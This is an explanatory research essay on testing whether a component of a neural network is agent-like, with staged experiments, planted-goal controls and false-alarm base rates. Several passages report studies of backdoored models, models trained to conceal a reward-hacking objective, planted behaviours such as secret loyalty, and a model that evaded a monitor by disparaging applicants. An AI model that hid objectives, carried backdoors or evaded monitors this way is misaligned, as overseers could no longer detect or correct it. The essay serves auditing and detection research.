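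| S has the function of reaching the exit | Training history | A function depends on which effects training rewarded |
| A state of S refers to the exit | Activations and the surroundings | The same state could track different things elsewhere |
| S maintains itself | The surroundings | Something outside S may be what keeps it going |
| Things can go well or badly for S | Depends on the theory of welfare | Some theories require goals, others feelings |
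| S is conscious | Interventions for a workspace, the hardware for integrated information | The theories look for different things |

### What the weights leave open

A network's weights and structure determine its activations on every possible input, as well as its output or, if it picks moves at random, the probability of each move. Chalmers relates weights and activations to the distinction between a person's lasting beliefs and current thoughts. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a network would hold a lasting belief of this kind in its weights. A current thought would correspond to a pattern of activations.

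Once we have said what comparing routes requires, the weights determine whether S does it, but working out the answer may still be impossible in practice. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points to research on backdoors, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger. Someone can use cryptographic methods to build a backdoor into a language model so that no feasible search for the trigger will set it off. Testers would then never see the response, even though the weights determine it.

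A part's history, however, can't always be determined from the weights. Suppose two laboratories happen to train identical maze networks. The first rewarded its network for reaching an exit, which was always in the top-right corner. The second rewarded its network for reaching that corner, whether or not there was an exit. If a part's function is the effect for which training kept it, S has the function of finding exits in the first network and of finding the corner in the second, but nobody could tell from the weights which function it has.

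What a state refers to may also depend on things outside the network. If a pattern in S responds to anything yellow, we might say it represents cheese in mazes that contain cheese, and sponges in mazes where the only yellow objects are sponges. Whether S is conscious also depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

Researchers can still predict where S will steer the network. They can also investigate a distinction Chalmers considers crucial for safety. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened, or it might aim to cause one. The difference depends partly on what the representation does inside the system, which researchers can test.

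### Testing component S in stages

Researchers could first test whether S is separable. Removing S should stop the network from reaching the exit but not from avoiding walls, and removing random groups of units of the same size should not have this effect. If S fails this test, it may be an arbitrary slice of a process that runs throughout the network, though a larger sub-network could still be agent-like. Mini and colleagues describe the goals of their cheese-seeking network as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable", so a real candidate might well fail.

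The next step is to test whether S represents where the available moves would lead, including moves the network doesn't make. If S holds only the current position and the next move, a memorised table is a sufficient explanation.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for similar information in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model navigated grids presented as text. On 11-by-11 grids, a non-linear probe correctly identified the contents of 76% of the squares, compared with 39% for a linear probe. On average, the non-linear probe placed the goal less than two steps from its true location. Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. After the model had reasoned in writing, this probe predicted the first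 move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

However, the team could not easily change the model's moves by patching the same activations. When they patched in activations from a grid with the goal or the player somewhere else, the model's choices changed only if they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. A good probe result for S would therefore need a follow-up test of whether changing the outcome that S represents for a move changes how often S selects that move.

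Researchers have to vary more than one option to test whether S compares them. In the earlier example, S chose a 5-step left route over an 8-step right one, and should have switched when researchers raised the 5 to 12. But S would also switch if it followed a fixed rule, such as avoiding any left route of more than 8 steps. If researchers also raise the right route to 12 steps, S should switch only when the left route exceeds 12. If S still switches once the left route exceeds 8, it isn't comparing the routes.

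If S passes, researchers can replace its target with another location, such as the bottom-left corner. The network should then head there from any starting point and find its way around new walls. If only the next move changes, the supposed target is more likely to be a trigger for particular moves. If the network wanders, the edit may just have disrupted it. Even a successful edit might have changed a belief about where the exit is rather than a goal. To check, researchers could show the network the exit in a different place, which should correct a belief about the exit's location but leave a goal of reaching the bottom-left corner intact.

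The fifth stage tests whether S pursues the same target in unfamiliar mazes. If it does so only in mazes like those used in training, a collection of local rules of thumb is the better explanation. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how well the model navigated.

But the model also moved towards keys that served no purpose. In a grid with no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, one of which had a key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games. A hidden goal of collecting keys would produce much the same results. Lengthening the detour could help distinguish these explanations by testing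 whether the model still plans a route to a key that is not nearby.

Failures at this stage are hard to interpret. On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the grid the probe decoded, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. Some of that agreement could be luck, since in an open grid two of the four moves often bring the player closer to the goal. If S heads for the wrong square, researchers should likewise check where S represents the target before concluding that it has no target.

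Finally, researchers can make the rest of the network mark a different destination. If S steers towards the new destination, it is a planner for targets set by the rest of the network. If S keeps steering towards the top-right corner, it has its own target.

S could still pass every stage with a distance map if it recalculated the map from a stored target and chose moves by comparing the distances. Some people might call S agent-like on that basis, but those who think an agent has to form plans would want a further test, such as replacing part of a route without changing its length.

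### Networks with a planted goal

Researchers would need to test this procedure on networks where they know the right answer before relying on it. Sharkey and colleagues describe several ways to make such networks. Researchers can compile a known program into a network's weights, or train an ordinary network while forcing it to use a particular causal structure. They can also restrict which parts of the network learn from which examples.

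For a positive control, researchers could train one part of a maze network to steer towards the corner while the rest learns to reach the exit. For negative controls, they could use the same architecture and mazes but train that part to store moves, or to plan routes to a destination it receives from elsewhere. The controls should match in overall performance and in how hard they are to understand. Otherwise, a detector might learn to recognise extra training or complexity. Whoever applies the test should not know which network is which.

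*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), used a similar blind test for a whole model. They gave a language model an objective that involved reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how success is measured) and trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

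Their success shows that investigators can sometimes discover a model's objective even when the model conceals it, but not that any part of the model is an agent. The objective belonged to the model's policy as a whole, and many components could have contributed to it without having goals of their own. Investigators can also find a hidden objective without locating the components that carry it. For example, one technique from the same research makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because it may reveal in that role what it has learned to hide as an assistant. To find an agent-like part, a team would have to identify the components that carry the objective and then test them in something like the stages above.

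*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An automated investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% when it also had a tool that generated many passages for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models, but they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average for the models trained most effectively not to confess.

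These models would be imperfect controls for a detector of goals. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's representations. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. The team did encounter false leads when they steered models towards honesty, as the models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have.

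It can also be unclear whether training a model to pursue a goal has given it one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which avoided the penalty. It might have planned to mislead the monitor, or it might just have acquired a reflex to criticise certain people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex but say it would take an investigation to find out. They think models with deliberately trained behaviours raise the same difficulty as ordinary ones.

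For S, this creates a risk of circular reasoning. If researchers use the staged test to confirm that a network learned a planted goal, they can't also use that network to show that the test works. A compiled network avoids this problem because its designers know the mechanism, but it may look very different from a trained one. Networks trained with an enforced structure are a reasonable compromise, as long as researchers can verify that structure without using the test they want to validate.

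### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if agent-like sub-networks were rare. Suppose that 1 sub-network in 1,000 is agent-like, and that a detector recognises 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the others (its specificity). These figures are invented, since nobody knows how common agent-like sub-networks are or has a detector with known accuracy. With these figures, only about 2% of the sub-networks the detector flagged would be agent-like.

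Among 100,000 sub-networks, 100 would be agent-like and the detector would flag 90 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

A second test with the same accuracy would raise this to about 24% for sub-networks that failed both tests, and a third would raise it to about 85% for those that failed all three. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. Two tests that both rely on probes might go wrong on the same distance map.

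Researchers would also need many negative controls to show that false alarms are rare enough. If a detector raised no false alarms on 3,000 networks without agent-like parts, researchers could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, slightly more than half of its alarms in the example would still be wrong. A detector is therefore better for choosing which parts to study than for deciding what they are.

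### Two recent proposals

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a condition that a system has to meet to be an agent, although meeting it isn't enough. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems respond directly to their input and have no memory. A simple thermostat is an example.
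- Class II systems can have memory, but the rule by which they transform their input never changes.
- In Class III systems, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity.

For Class III, they write

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

where I is the input, R the response, ε random noise and 𝒯 the rule. 𝒢 determines how the response changes the rule. Only Class III systems can be agents.

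The proposal is attractive for opaque components because researchers can look for these properties without knowing what a component does. Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostat and two memristors, electrical parts whose resistance depends on past voltage or current. One memristor was ordinary, and the other also adjusted its own sensitivity. On a graph of output against input, the ordinary memristor traced a steady loop, which indicates memory, while the self-adjusting one traced a loop that drifted over time.

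The classes are harder to apply to trained networks. A planner in a frozen network without memory would be in Class II at most, however well it planned, because its rule never changes. For a network with memory, the answer depends on what counts as the rule. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, as Class III. But if the weights are frozen, such a network has a fixed rule and a changing internal state, like the ordinary memristor in Class II. We could count the internal state as part of the rule, but then the ordinary memristor would seem to belong in Class III too, since its state changes with the current through it. The Sokoban network, which keeps its activations between moves, could go in either class. Until someone resolves this, the condition is of little help even for ruling components out.

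*Weight Oracles* proposes training a language model to answer questions about another network from its weights. Kabra and colleagues first tested whether a language model with 3 billion weights could predict a tiny transformer's output when given its roughly 2,000 weights. When the language model had to simulate a whole block of the transformer at once, its accuracy stalled at 45% because it had learned a shortcut that ignored most of the weights. Accuracy reached 99% when the language model did only the multiplications and ordinary code did the rest.

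They then trained a language model to answer 17 questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons or an unusually strong pathway. The training networks had harmless abnormalities but included no backdoors. On 50 clean networks and 50 with a standard type of backdoor, the model's AUROC was 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a random backdoored network is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four types of backdoor, the model scored 0.81. The strongest hand-made statistical detector also scored 0.93 on the standard type, but only 0.45 on a much fainter one, on which the language model scored 0.77.

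This result is encouraging for backdoors in tiny networks, but Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle detects statistical traces of backdoors, not the mechanism. Starting from the model trained to simulate networks lowered the overall score to 0.73, so learning to carry out a network's computations did not help much with these questions. Whether S has a goal depends on what S computes, and no known statistical trace distinguishes planners from distance maps. The oracle also flagged 20% of clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors. If 1 network in 1,000 had such a backdoor, only about 0.5% of the flagged networks would have one.

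### Is it too early to look for agency?

A sceptic could say that researchers should understand simpler structures in small networks before trying to distinguish agent-like subsystems from opaque ones. Agency seems to depend on goals and search, and researchers can't yet define either precisely enough to recognise it in an arbitrary network. They can barely measure how much two parts of a network interact. Similarly, someone who disturbed an old electronic calculator a few atoms at a time would learn little about how it divides numbers unless they already knew about transistors and had some method of division in mind.

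Comparing a language model before and after reinforcement learning may not show which changes made it more agentic, because the training might also have improved its skills, altered its goals and changed many weights for no particular reason. A component that differs between the two versions could reflect any of these effects.

Controls could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could train an already goal-directed model to pursue a different goal that requires no new skills, which should mainly reveal changes in goals. They could improve another model's skills without reinforcement learning. They could also restore groups of attention heads to their earlier weights. In a chess-playing model, restoring one group might lead to illegal moves, and restoring another might lead to legal but short-sighted ones. Both results would suggest what to investigate next, though neither would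 identify an agent.

Waiting is also risky. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that strategically deceives its developers might behave well in ordinary tests, which is when evidence from inside it would be most valuable. Methods for finding goals will take time to validate, and researchers can build the necessary controls now.

The sceptical argument seems a good reason not to train a general "agency detector" yet, because nobody could say how to label its training data. It is a weaker reason to delay the staged test, because researchers can find out without defining agency whether S represents a target, whether changing that target redirects the network, and whether S keeps the same target when the other parts have a different one. A maze network is also small enough to start with.
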